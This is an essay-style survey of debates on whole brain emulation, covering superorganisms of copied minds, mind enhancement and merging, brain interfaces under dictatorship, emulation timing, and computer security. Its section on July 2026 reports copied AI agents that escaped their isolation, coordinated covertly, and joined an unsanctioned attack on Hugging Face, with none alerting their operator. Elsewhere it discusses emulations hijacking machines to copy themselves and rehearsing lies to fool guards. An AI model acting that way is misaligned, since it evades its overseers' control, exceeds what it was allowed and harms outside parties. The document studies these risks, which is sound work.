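Hanson replied to Shulman in an October 2011 blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs* (Hanson, 2011). He separated the claim that evolution in general favours large groups with shared values from the claim that emulations are especially suited to forming them. He doubted the general claim and thought the claim about emulations proved much less than Shulman wanted.

Hanson pointed out that sharing values works best on a small scale, both in nature and in human society. The parts of one animal's brain have more similar values than the members of its species do, and a sports team or a firm is more united than a nation. As parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, their values may also change, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources. He also doubted that a mind's values can be separated from the rest of it and installed everywhere like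 a small file.

This is a good objection to the general claim, but Shulman's method avoids part of it. An operator who restarts a tested copy does not have to find or isolate its values, because restarting the copy restores the whole mind. Families and nations are also not close parallels, since their members have never been exact copies. The cells of a body are a better parallel, because trillions of them, nearly all with the same genes, cooperate to the point of dying for the body.

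Hanson's point about innovation is harder to answer, because copies become better at different jobs as they learn, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A single emulation chosen for its average performance across many jobs may be much worse at each of them than a specialist. The operator can save new states after each round of learning, as Shulman proposed, but every new state may have picked up new values and would need testing again. Frequent resets also limit how much a superorganism's members can learn on the job.

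How much Hanson's objection matters depends on the work. A scientist reset every week would be of little use on a ten-year project. A prison guard or treaty inspector does much the same work from month to month, so resetting would reduce their usefulness far less. The objection therefore weakens the prediction that superorganisms will dominate the whole economy more than it weakens the warning about police and armies.

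He also thought that making a mind more loyal might make it worse at something else, such as mental agility, because genes and culture have already long shaped humans to work in loyal teams. Neither he nor Shulman offered measurements to show how large this loss would be.

According to Hanson, property, contracts and trade could provide most of the economic gains without any special loyalty. Before a copy starts, the emulation can agree that the copy will receive certain resources and that the copy's life will end when it can no longer pay for hardware. Farmers have long lived under similar terms, since they might starve if their land did not provide enough food. Copies that share values might be less likely to steal from each other, but they would still need protection from theft by other lineages. Once a legal system provided that protection, extending it to disputes within a lineage would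 cost little.

This removes much of the economic case for strong loyalty. A firm could hire one-hour copies under contract, and the copies would need only to accept terms they remembered agreeing to. This arrangement is less reassuring for the copies, because an enforceable contract would let the operator delete one that had changed its mind. Contracts also work only where somebody can enforce them, and no court can do that between two hostile states or between conspirators in a failed coup. Shared values would be most useful in these cases, and Hanson acknowledged that the gains from coordination can be huge in war.

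Hanson concluded that copying might make organisations somewhat larger than today's, but that nothing in the argument led to one group covering the whole world. This is a fair criticism of any prediction that one lineage would outgrow all the others. But Hanson did not discuss Shulman's route to a singleton through inspection treaties, which allows the lineages to remain separate.

In a later addition to the post, Hanson accepted that all the workers in some range of tasks might be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and that these copies would share values more easily and could coordinate "a bit better". He saw no reason to expect much more coordination on larger scales. But if policing were one of those tasks, a country's entire police force could share one person's values. Whoever chose that person would gain a dangerous amount of power, even if no superorganism controlled the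 wider economy.

### Copied AI agents in July 2026

The nearest observed case involves AI agents, not emulations. In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and intended to keep them isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them, largely instances of one internal model, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an unsanctioned attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which Cotra, one of the investigators, called "peer altruism" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that investigators found only a handful of agents that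 considered alerting OpenAI, and none that did. This is evidence that copied software can cooperate on a large scale without anyone having planned it, and that some copies will risk their own tasks to help the others. It is weak evidence about copied people, because the agents were not models of human brains and had no human fear of death. Many of those that took risks also had little to lose, because they were near the end of their runs or believed that they had already failed. METR found that the agents' coordination sometimes broke down into conflict, and its analysis of the records relied heavily on error-prone AI tools. The detail most relevant to Shulman's proposal is that the agents cooperated against their operator's wishes. Tests of one copy at a time might not reveal what many copies would do once they could talk to each other.

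## Enhanced minds and minds joined to machines (from 2012)

The people in Shulman's superorganisms are unusual only in their numbers and their attitude to deletion. But an operator might also give an emulation abilities that no human has, or connect several minds together. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) surveyed what such changes could add to a mind's optimization power, meaning its ability to achieve its goals, which depends on its allies and resources as well as its intelligence. He worried that digital minds as a group might come to have more of this power than humanity while wanting very different things. On this view, whether an added ability raises or lowers the risk depends largely on the goals of the mind or whoever controls it.

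### Speed, memory and new abilities

A mind that runs 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month of thinking time every year. Larger gains might compound, because fast-thinking engineers could design faster computers and then run on them. Suppose a team of emulations needs two years to design a computer twice as fast as its own. The next design would take one year, the one after that six months, and even an endless series of designs would take no more than four years. But somebody also has to build each machine, which Sotala names as one possible bottleneck. If construction always takes six months, ten generations take about nine years, and later ones still arrive about six months apart however fast the engineers think.

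Recent computers have gained more from extra processors than from faster ones, but doubling the number of processors usually speeds up a program less than doubling their speed. If n processors can share a fraction f of a program's work, Amdahl's law says that the program will run 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast as on one processor. If 95% of the work can be shared, 1,000 processors will run the program only about 20 times as fast.

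Sotala suggests that extra processors might give a mind something like a larger working memory, letting it follow more trains of thought at once. He cites the correlation between brain size and intelligence within rats, within humans and across species. This is weak evidence that enlarging an adult brain would make it more intelligent, because a naturally large brain has grown and learned as a whole.

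New mental modules might matter more. The visual cortex lets people see a blue object as blue in yellow or red light. Sotala describes a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for a "codic cortex", which would let a mind perceive just as directly that two differently written programs do the same thing. A programmer with this sense might be superb at both repairing and breaking into the software that runs power stations. Direct links to machinery would add to the danger, because an emulation that could operate factories, vehicles or weapons would no longer need people to carry out its decisions.

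An emulation might also hijack computers to run copies of itself. Sotala estimated that a network of hijacked personal computers could run 12,000 copies of a digital mind, if each machine were a hundred times as powerful as those of 2012 and each copy needed 10¹³ arithmetical operations a second. But the same paper gives Sandberg and Bostrom's range of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations a second as the most likely requirement for an emulation. Even at the bottom of that range, the whole network could run only one emulation, at about an eighth of normal speed. The estimate is therefore more relevant to artificial minds that need far less computing power than emulations do.

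### Edited motives

Restarting a worker from a rested state removes boredom for a while. Sotala points out that an operator might instead edit the emulation so that it no longer felt bored or tired. He also describes "wireheading", in which a mind changes itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it is not. An emulation grieving for dead friends might give itself the delusion that they were still alive. It might then have no wish to undo the change, because nothing would seem wrong to it.

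Some edits to an emulated mind could make the world safer. People with higher intelligence scores tend to be less prone to overconfidence and hindsight bias, which suggests to Sotala that limited mental capacity causes some of our errors. An emulation might be able to correct these errors in itself. A government whose advisers were less overconfident might start fewer wars. But a government that could edit out overconfidence could probably also remove a soldier's pity or make him devoted to one leader.

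Editing would also weaken one of the main reasons for trusting emulations: we know roughly what people are like. Sotala notes that we predict other minds partly by assuming they resemble our own, and that even our own minds are hard to predict, since when calm we tend to overestimate how well we will control ourselves when angry or aroused. An emulation with edited motives could still have a familiar face and voice, so people would keep making assumptions about it that were no longer true.

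### Would alteration mostly do damage?

Brains did not evolve to be upgraded, and an altered one might well end up epileptic, deluded or slow. Sotala acknowledges that most of the advantages he lists, apart from better hardware and copying, depend on minds being easy to understand and modify. He cites Richard Loosemore's argument that it may be impossible to predict a mind's behavior from the rules its parts follow. Sotala also asks whether general intelligence can be explained by a compact theory, like relativity, or is a collection of special tricks. If Loosemore is right, or if intelligence is a collection of tricks, improving minds would be slow and involve a lot of guessing.

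Even without knowing which changes will help, an operator with copies can search by trial and error, as in Shulman's training experiments. If one change in a thousand helps, an operator who tries 5,000 different changes, each on a separate copy, has a better than 99% chance of at least one success.

It may be harder to recognise which copies have improved. Suppose the operator alters 100,000 copies and 100 of them improve. A test that passes every improved copy but also wrongly passes 1% of the others would pass about 1,100 copies, of which only one in eleven is better. Further tests of different kinds would remove most of the copies that passed wrongly. Running the copies at 100 times normal speed would also let the testers observe ten years of a copy's life in about five weeks.

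Even so, Sotala accepts that some changes could cause problems that appear only after a long time. Testers would quickly notice a fault in arithmetic, but they might miss a gradual loss of sympathy for others, particularly if they were measuring output. The reply is therefore convincing for skills but much less so for motives. It also assumes that someone is willing to create and delete thousands of damaged people.

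### Joining minds together

In a second 2012 paper, *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Harri Valpola describe how separate minds might join. They start with the thick bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. When surgeons cut this bundle to treat severe epilepsy, each half can end up responding to information that the other half does not receive. Sotala and Valpola imagine the reverse operation, in which new connections turn two minds into one.

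They propose using an exocortex, an artificial extension of the cortex that connects to a living brain through an implant. They argue that all areas of the cortex process information in broadly similar ways, and that connected areas learn to exchange it. An artificial area that worked the same way might therefore learn to communicate with its natural neighbours. Over time it could take over some of their work and hold more of the person's memories and skills. Two people with exocortices could then connect through the artificial parts, which should be easier than wiring one living brain to another.

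Sotala could cite early research on prostheses for the hippocampus and cerebellum, but nobody has built an exocortex, a prosthetic extension of the brain. The corpus callosum, which connects the brain's two hemispheres, has roughly 200 million fibres, far more than any current implant has channels. People also attach different meanings to the same words, and their brains presumably store those meanings differently, so a link between two adults would have to learn to translate between them.

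Copies of one emulation would not need surgery to join their minds, and at first they would need little translation. If they could merge after working separately, that would weaken Hanson's objection that specialised copies cannot pool what they have learned.

Colleagues might join their minds to exchange ideas without putting them into words, and a novice might do so to borrow an expert's skill. Someone with an ageing brain could keep memories in the exocortex that would otherwise be lost. Sotala also thinks that people devoted to a common goal might join to make sure they all kept working towards it. Large groups usually struggle with free riders, because each member benefits from the group's success whether or not they contribute, but members who had merged completely would have no separate interests to pursue.

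The depth of the connection would determine what happens to a member who disagrees. If the link carried only messages, a dissenter could keep quiet, as people do now. If it also carried feelings and intentions, the others might notice the disagreement and apply pressure before the dissenter had decided whether to voice it. A complete merger would turn the disagreement into doubts within a single mind, and those doubts might soon fade if most of the contributing minds had never shared them.

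Leaving could also be difficult. A member who had come to rely on shared memories and skills would lose them on disconnecting, and might be much less capable than before joining. Someone who joined freely could therefore become unable to leave, even if no one forced them to stay.

A group mind might be safer for the wider world than a superorganism if its members began with different values and kept some of those differences after merging. It would be more dangerous if one member's aims came to dominate. Sotala observes that ordinary organisations suffer from groupthink and that small interest groups often take them over. Merging might end quarrels inside an organisation, but it would also remove the people who leak documents, refuse orders or resign.

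### Interfaces in living brains

A brain–computer interface passes signals between a living brain and a computer. Rafferty (2021), in the *Journal of Futures Studies*, argues that such devices could make dictatorships permanent. Some interfaces read brain activity, and experimental ones have translated it into speech and distinguished positive from negative emotions. In one experiment, a consumer device detected that people recognised faces they did not consciously remember. Other devices stimulate the brain, and doctors already use them to treat Parkinson's disease and chronic pain. Stimulation can also produce pain, fear and other emotions.

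A dictator today cannot see what officials think, so a careful opponent may survive inside the regime for years. Rafferty expects future interfaces to reveal attitudes by matching a person's emotions to the accompanying thoughts. The state could then punish a disloyal thought as it occurred, or stimulate affection for the leader and suppress anger. With no internal opposition, and with nuclear weapons to deter invasion, the regime would have little left to fear. This would also give ordinary dictatorships a reason to become totalitarian.

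Rafferty's most original point is that interfaces could eventually make every country a dictatorship, even if none conquered another. This would happen if interfaces stopped dictatorships from becoming democracies while democracies still sometimes became dictatorships.

It matters a lot whether interfaces stopped dictatorships from becoming free or only made this rarer. Suppose, using invented rates, that 1% of free countries fall to dictatorship each year and 2% of dictatorships become free. In the long run, a third of countries will be dictatorships. If no dictatorship ever becomes free again, half of the free countries will be gone in about 70 years, and eventually all of them will. But if interfaces only cut the second rate from 2% to 0.2%, about a sixth of countries will be free at any given time in the long run. That world would be terrible, but any dictatorship in it could still become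 free.

There are good reasons to doubt that the rate would fall to zero. The regime would need to implant nearly everyone with a cheap, precise device that both read and stimulated the brain. Detecting an official's anger does not show whether it is directed at the leader or at a colleague. Somebody also has to run the system, so rulers who did not exempt themselves would be at the mercy of their technicians. Rulers who did exempt themselves could still plot against each other.

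Rafferty considers several defences but has little confidence in any of them. International bans have created norms against landmines and chemical weapons, but governments often abandon legal protections in a crisis. Controlling materials helps limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but brain interfaces need no rare ingredient, and companies plan to sell them to the public. Good devices that only read the brain might satisfy consumers, or might make them want more. An electromagnetic pulse could disable the implants, which Rafferty suggests would return people to their uninfluenced state. They would probably not recover completely, since years of punishment and reward would leave habits and fears behind. The pulse could also badly hurt anyone who needed an implant for medical reasons.

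The security problems of present devices are much smaller. Attackers could steal private information or interfere with a device that a patient depends on, and Rafferty cites earlier work on identity theft, blackmail and physical harm. *Security in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (López Bernal, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2019) describes a trend towards devices that connect brains to the internet and to each other, which would give attackers more ways in. *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends minimising network connections, along with other measures to protect patients' safety and data.

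These are dangers to individual patients. They would threaten a whole society only if a large part of the population used connected devices with the same weakness. Better security would not necessarily protect people from their own government, because a regime that ordered the implants would control access to them. Rafferty lists cyberattacks among the possible ways to free people from such a regime.

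### Making living people more intelligent

People's intelligence can be raised without giving anyone else access to their brains. Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, argues that human intelligence amplification would reduce the risk of extinction from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all kinds of mental work. He works on amplification himself and published the essay partly to invite counterarguments. A companion essay, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, collects reasons why amplification might increase the risk. He is mainly interested in gains of 30 to 50 IQ points, enough to make an average person a genius. He thinks the most practical method is reprogenetics, which means influencing the genes of future children. His *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* summarises the options in a table of numbers that he says he made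 up.

Benson-Tilsen's best argument is that good outcomes usually take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, making a pile of nuclear material melt down is easier than getting useful power from it. Some tasks also allow only one attempt, so people cannot learn by trial and error. He believes that building a safe AGI is one of them, and therefore that extra brainpower would help the people trying to prevent disaster more than those who might cause one.

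He also expects millions of brilliant people to cure diseases and create wealth, which would leave less reason to gamble on AGI. Amplification would make the majority better at restraining a reckless minority if everyone had access to it, but if only a few did, they might escape control.

He also makes a shorter argument using the "reversal test". Making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, he says, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the best one, so raising it would probably help. The first step is weak, because someone who thinks clever people are the source of the danger could answer that a less intelligent humanity would be safer, since it would take longer to invent AGI.

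The main argument against amplification is that it could speed up dangerous AI research more than efforts to regulate it. Theoretical AI research depends on difficult ideas, needs only ordinary computers and is hard for governments to detect. Regulation depends more on explaining the danger, negotiating and giving people time to absorb it. Suppose a dangerous line of research needs 15 years of hard thinking, and a treaty to stop it needs ten years of talks that cleverness cannot shorten. If amplification doubles the researchers' speed, they will finish in seven and a half years, before the treaty is ready. Research on making AI safe would also speed up, but *HIA and X-risk part 2* raises the possibility that it would still not finish in time. Benson-Tilsen does not believe all the reasons he lists there, but he says some give him pause.

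Neither essay settles the question, and both assume that AGI will kill everyone unless somebody first works out how to make it safe. Amplification may also come too late. Children born with improved genes would need about twenty years to grow up, and Benson-Tilsen thinks there is a substantial chance that AGI will arrive within ten. He also sees a substantial chance that it will take many decades, and only in that case could these children make much difference.

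Amplifying human minds is much less useful for seizing power than emulating them, especially if access to amplification is open. A million amplified people would have different parents, friends and opinions, and some would probably expose or oppose a dangerous project that others had joined. A ruler who wanted their help would have to persuade or coerce each of them, whereas with emulation the ruler would need only one willing genius to copy.

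But mistakes are harder to correct. A developer cannot try a thousand versions of the same child and keep the best one. If a genetic change caused a mental illness that began at thirty, thousands of people might carry it before anyone noticed, and some would already have passed it on. The safeguards against mass production therefore make each experiment slower and riskier for the person involved.

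An exocortex would blur the difference between living people and emulations. The biological part of the brain still could not be copied, but memories and skills that had moved to the artificial part would be software. Whoever controlled that software could save it, alter it or give it to somebody else.

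## How timing, computer security and openness change the risk (2013–2014)

Hanson, Bostrom, Shulman and Sotala mostly asked what emulations would do once they existed. Eckersley and Sandberg asked whether the danger would also depend on how the technology arrived, and whether policy could make it safer. Peter Eckersley worked on encryption at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, and their paper treats emulation partly as a computer security problem. They concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came soon, and that much would depend on whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

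### Slow computers as a safeguard

Eckersley and Sandberg prefer that emulation arrive early because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. The first emulation might think more slowly than a living person, or need a machine so expensive that nobody would use it to replace an employee. An emulation running at a tenth of human speed could hardly outthink the rest of the world in the way Bostrom feared, and nobody could afford to test thousands of copies as Shulman described. As computers improved, governments would see wages begin to fall and could set up a tax like Hanson's before most people had lost their jobs.

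If emulation arrives early, there is also less time to prepare for it. But legislators rarely act on a technology that may never work, so ten years with a few slow emulations would probably be more useful than ten more years of waiting. This holds only if the early emulations are slow, which depends on what had been delaying their development.

### Which obstacle falls last

To emulate a person, engineers need a scan of the brain, enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model, and enough computing power to run it. If scanning or neuroscience is the last of these to be ready, there will already be spare computing power when the first emulation works, a surplus called a hardware overhang.

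Suppose the world's largest computer always costs $1 billion and doubles in power every two years, until it can run a single emulation at normal speed. If the scan and the neuroscience are ready by then, the world gets one emulation, which needs the entire $1 billion machine. If the neuroscience takes another 20 years, computing power doubles ten more times, and the largest machine can run 1,024 copies as soon as emulation becomes possible.

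| Years since the largest computer could run one emulation | Copies it can run if computing power was the last obstacle | Copies it can run if neuroscience arrives 20 years later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 32 | 0 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 32,768 |

After 20 years the two worlds have the same number of copies, but people in one have already lived with emulations for 20 years, while people in the other have no experience with them. The late emulations also cost about $1 million each instead of $1 billion, so anyone with a machine a thousandth the size of the largest could run one. The owner of the largest machine might prefer ten copies running at about 100 times normal speed, if software could divide each brain model among enough processors. Those ten would live through nearly two years in a week.

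The amount of warning also depends on which technology comes last. Sandberg (2014) points out in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* that when computing power comes last, scientists can show that the method works on smaller animals long before they can afford to run a human brain. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's. If the computing power needed grows in proportion, it must double roughly ten times, so a full mouse emulation could appear 20 years before a human one. When neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough may come suddenly, in a field that outsiders had stopped watching because it seemed to make no progress. A method that works on people would probably still work on mice first, but human emulation might follow as soon as a human scan could be prepared.

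Sandberg built a statistical model to explore which obstacle to emulation would be overcome last. Each run picks a level of detail close to the one the 2007 workshop favoured, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future path for the price of computing. Together these determine when enough computing power becomes affordable. Each run also picks dates for scanning and neuroscience. Serious scanning research begins within 30 years and usually takes about a decade, while the time needed for the neuroscience varies much more. Emulation arrives at the latest of the three dates.

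In 100,000 runs of Sandberg's model, computing power was the last technology to be ready 56% of the time, neuroscience 35% and scanning 8%. The model gave emulation a 50% chance of arriving before 2064, if it ever arrives. But when Sandberg used an older set of figures for computing costs, neuroscience came last in 51% of runs and computing power in 32%. When he assumed steady exponential growth in computing instead of growth that levels off, computing power generally came last and the median date moved to 2115. He warned that the model mostly combined his own guesses. It is therefore more useful for showing how much the chance of an overhang depends on the future price of computing than for predicting whether there will be one.

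Sandberg measured the overhang by the number of emulations that $1 million would buy on arrival, because he thought emulations would start to compete with human workers at about that price. When computing power came last, $1 million bought one emulation at most. When neuroscience or scanning came last, results clustered most densely below 1,000 emulations, but some runs gave billions. In the most extreme runs, brains turned out to be unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough came after decades of improvement in computers. He did not know how plausible these runs were.

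Electricity might further slow the early spread of emulations. In most runs an emulation used much more power than a living brain, and in some it needed more electricity than the world produced in 2010. This would mainly limit early emulations, until hardware improved. It would also make them hard to hide, because inspectors could look for buildings that used as much power as a city. If slow progress in neuroscience delayed emulations for long enough, they might need very little power.

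Eckersley later repeated the argument for an early date. *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), interview notes by the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists emulation research among the ways to reduce the risks of artificial general intelligence, on the grounds that an earlier emulation would run more slowly. The notes also raise the possibility that processors will stop improving before the neuroscience is ready, which would limit the overhang. Eckersley thought that engineers would probably find other ways to make progress, since a working brain already fits inside a human head.

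Computers have improved a great deal since 2014, but nobody has yet emulated a mouse. Emulations can therefore still arrive gradually, as Eckersley and Sandberg hoped, only if emulating a human takes more computing power than today's largest machines can supply.

### Scanning brains before understanding them

Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. They call this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario.

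A larger starting population would help most if it contained many different people. If scanning worked 15 years before anyone could run the scans, a project could scan thousands of volunteers in the meantime. Once neuroscience had advanced enough to run them, a machine with room for 1,024 emulations could run 1,024 different people. If scanning came last, operators might make many emulations from a few brains, as Sandberg notes, and all 1,024 might be copies of the first volunteer. That would be particularly dangerous if the volunteer had sociopathy or other dangerous traits. Eckersley's interview notes list emulations of such people among the main risks.

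However, operators with a thousand scans would not have to use them all. Hanson's lenders would still pay for copies of whoever was most productive. A larger collection would also make it easier to find someone with the attitude to deletion that a superorganism needs. Having many different scans early on might only delay the dominance of one person's copies.

The suggestion is also hard to combine with the preference for slow computers. If thousands of scans are made before the neuroscience is ready, computers will probably improve in the meantime, so the emulations may be varied but arrive all at once. They would be varied and also arrive gradually only if neuroscientists succeeded after scanning was well under way but before computers became powerful enough, and nobody can schedule a discovery that precisely. Avoiding a large overhang seems more important, because variety at the start would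 help little if nobody had time to write laws protecting it.

### Stealing machines and minds

Hanson's emulations pay rent for their hardware. Eckersley and Sandberg considered what would happen if emulations, or the people running them, could take it instead. They think emulation is comparatively safe if owners can enforce property rights in CPU cycles (ticks of a processor's clock, used as units of computing time), but they expect it to be more destabilising for relations between states if cycles are easy to steal.

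A criminal who hijacks a thousand computers today still has only one person's time and skill, but an emulated hijacker could run a copy of itself on each machine. In the interview notes published by Open Philanthropy, Eckersley reasoned that copies with a common goal would need little management, so an emulation with 1,000 times the resources might have 1,000 times the capacity. That estimate is too high for work that is hard to divide, but breaking into computers is easy to divide because each copy can try a different target. If each copy captured one more suitable machine a week, 1,000 copies would become about a million in ten weeks.

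The same arithmetic could lead to war. Suppose two hostile states each run a million emulations on a million machines. If one captures 30% of the other's machines in a surprise attack, it will have 1.3 million against 700,000, and it can put the captured machines to work at once. Each government knows that the other could do this, so even one that wants peace has a reason to strike first. Eckersley included this incentive among the risks of emulation and warned that such attacks might escalate in unexpected ways. Bombing is less tempting because it destroys the enemy's factories instead of capturing them. If good security cut the share of machines an attacker could capture from 30% to 1%, the attacker would gain very little, and renting more computers would be cheaper than fighting.

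Stolen emulations might be more valuable than stolen machines. A thief who copied a saved state would get a trained worker with all the original's knowledge, and the owner might not notice, because the original file would still be there. A foreign intelligence service could restart a stolen weapons designer thousands of times, trying different threats and promises until one worked. It could also rehearse a lie on a stolen guard until it found one that would fool every other guard started from the same state. Such theft is probably the most direct way for insecure computers to lead to a war that kills ordinary people, because the victim's government could not get its secrets back and might decide that the only way to stop the copies working for its enemy was to bomb the data centre that ran them.

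The size of the files would give owners some protection. If a saved state took up a petabyte, or a million gigabytes, copying it over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection would take about nine days, and somebody might notice the traffic. An employee could avoid using the network by carrying the data out on a case of storage drives.

Theft of computing time would also change which emulations survived. Eckersley thought selection might favour aggressiveness as well as the joyless efficiency Bostrom had described. An aggressive emulation that is bad at its job goes broke if computing time is secure, but may leave the most copies if computing time is easy to steal.

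Eckersley and Sandberg named one of their scenarios "The Attacker Always Wins". A contributor to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a discussion among members of a science-fiction project, found the scenario disturbing. The contributor added that things might be worse if other AI came first, because a capable AI could probably hack or enslave an emulation easily.

### Open or closed research

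Eckersley and Sandberg think that open development would make emulation safer if owners can keep their computers secure. Under open research, several groups would probably reach a working emulation at about the same time, so none would have the lead that Bostrom's takeover requires. Outsiders could look for mistakes in the software, and governments would have less reason to suspect a rival of hiding a breakthrough. Eckersley made a similar point about AI in 2015, when he worried that private development at large companies might concentrate power in a few hands. He added that people would have to weigh this concern against the possible harms of openness.

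Eckersley and Sandberg think openness may be more dangerous if computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable. A thief who wants to run someone else's emulation needs the program, a saved state and a computer. Open research makes the program freely available, and bad security lets the thief get the other two. Without openness, the thief would also have to steal or rebuild software that may have taken a large team many years to write.

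They saw some arguments that computers could be made secure enough, so they tentatively recommended open scientific methods and open-source software. This advice covers only methods and code, so a project could follow it and still keep every volunteer's scan private. That would be sensible only if the project's machines were secure enough to keep the scans private.

Publishing is also much harder to undo than secrecy, because a closed project can release its code later, but nobody can recall a program that thousands of people have downloaded. Until the security question is settled, this is a good reason to be cautious about publishing the final steps towards a human emulation. It is a weaker reason to hide early work on small animals, which would not by itself let a thief run an emulation of a person.

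### Computer security since 2014

According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* (2015), Eckersley was one of the researchers who believed that engineers would have to rebuild existing hardware from the ground up. Attackers can learn secrets from "side channels", such as the time a chip takes to run a piece of code or the power it uses. Computers also contain smaller computers with designs from the 1980s and 1990s, which nobody has thoroughly re-engineered to resist modern attacks. He knew of no credible plan to secure the chips that connect mobile phones to the network.

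This does not quite contradict the 2014 paper, because if engineers could remove the weaknesses by rebuilding the hardware, the insecurity would be deep but avoidable. However, it is unclear whether anyone would pay for the rebuilding. Eckersley observed that companies usually reward AI researchers for solving a problem first, not for security, and a company racing to sell the first emulation might well do the same.

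His warning about side channels looked justified in January 2018, when researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre. These weaknesses in most of the world's processors could let one program read another's data by timing small operations. Such a leak would be far too slow to copy a whole emulation, but it could reveal the password that protects one. Manufacturers and software companies issued fixes, some of which slowed computers.

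Criminals also steal computing time itself, regularly breaking into servers and cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense. So far these thefts have been limited. Companies that rent out computers have grown enormously over the same years, which they could not have done if they had lost control of most of their machines.

Well-funded attackers can do much more. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Bybit noticed the theft quickly because the money was gone. The owner of a stolen emulation might not notice, because a thief could copy it and leave the original in place.

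Open-source software has a mixed record. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long, and traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used open-source compression program. Somebody had spent more than two years winning the trust of the program's volunteer maintainer to put it there. Openness let a stranger join the project under a false name, but it also helped the engineer find the backdoor before it reached most computers.

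The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 bypassed their isolation from inside. Anyone running emulations would likewise have to keep the emulations in as well as keep attackers out, and an emulation that wanted to leave could help an outside attacker.

Owners control most computing time, but determined attackers can steal almost anything they target, so neither of the two cases fits this record. This level of security is enough for ordinary commerce, but probably not for files that contain emulations of a country's weapons designers. This evidence makes the argument for openness weaker than it seemed in 2014, at least for the last stages of the work.

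The record also comes from a world where skilled hackers are scarce, and copying would make them plentiful for both attackers and defenders. An attacker needs to find only one flaw, but a defender who finds it first can repair it on every machine. If the defender's copies find 190 of a program's 200 serious flaws before anyone uses the program, the attacker's copies may still find one of the other ten. If the defender's copies find all 200, having many copies no longer helps the attacker. Nobody knows whether it could ever be possible to find every serious flaw in software as complicated as a brain emulator.

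Using the same design everywhere would let defenders concentrate their effort, but a single successful attack could compromise every machine. The August notes from Open Philanthropy leave open the choice between one well-defended design and many different ones.

Even perfectly secure software would not protect the buildings that house the emulations from physical attack. The notes also mention a 2013 sniper attack on a Californian electrical substation, which took 27 days to repair. A government that could not hack its rival's emulations might still be able to cut off their power.

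### Cooperative and competitive cultures

Eth, Foust and Whale give more weight to the political setting in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014), which appeared in the same special issue as Eckersley and Sandberg's paper. They asked whether emulation could arrive by 2063. They were especially uncertain whether engineers would develop tiny probes that could collect data inside a living brain, and whether the culture surrounding emulation would become cooperative or competitive.

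They drew four plausible scenarios from these uncertainties. They judged it most likely that emulation would succeed and that people would use it for "moderately cooperative ends".

The probes could affect the risk as well as the date. If technicians had to destroy a brain to scan it, the original person could not object to what an employer or government later did with the copies. Someone scanned by probes might still be alive, and could go to court or tell the newspapers. Scanning that did not kill people would also attract many more volunteers, which would help provide the varied starting population that Eckersley and Sandberg thought might be safer.

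In a competitive culture, rival projects would be more likely to hide their progress and postpone expensive security work. If they cooperated, they could agree on safeguards and share the cost of building secure hardware. The forecast of moderate cooperation is only partly reassuring, because one uncooperative government would be enough for a surprise attack.

Culture also depends on security. The two states in the earlier example would find it hard to trust each other while either could seize 30% of the other's machines overnight. If neither could seize more than 1%, they could risk cooperating even with little trust.

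## The copies as victims (2014–2017)

If thieves stole an emulated weapons designer from a government, the designer would have more to fear than the government, which could lose its secrets. The thieves could threaten a copy of the designer, reset it and threaten it again. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg asked what people may ethically do to an emulation.

The question occurred to him one evening when he switched off his office computer and realised he was deleting a simulated neural network. As he recalled in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he decided the network was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria he squashed as he crossed the floor, but he thought a complex enough network might be worth caring about.

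### Treating an emulated animal like the real one

Researchers will probably emulate animals before people, and some hope that emulations will replace laboratory animals. Sandberg expected no agreement on whether software can suffer, and no easy way to prove it. He therefore proposed a principle of analogy, under which researchers should assume that an emulated animal may have the same mental properties as the living one, and treat it accordingly, unless they have evidence against this. Under this principle, if pinching a living rat's tail is cruel, so is pinching an emulated rat's tail.

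In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg gave examples of evidence that an emulated animal might not be conscious. The electrical activity inside the model might look nothing like the animal's, or it might resemble an epileptic seizure, though he found the seizure more worrying.

The rule need not be hard to follow. An experimenter could leave out the signals that correspond to pain, which might work far better than real painkillers. This would not help research on pain itself, though, and animals can also suffer from fear or monotony. Living animals would also still be needed for some time. io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports Sandberg's point that emulations must be accurate before they can replace laboratory animals, and that making them accurate will probably require experiments on those animals.

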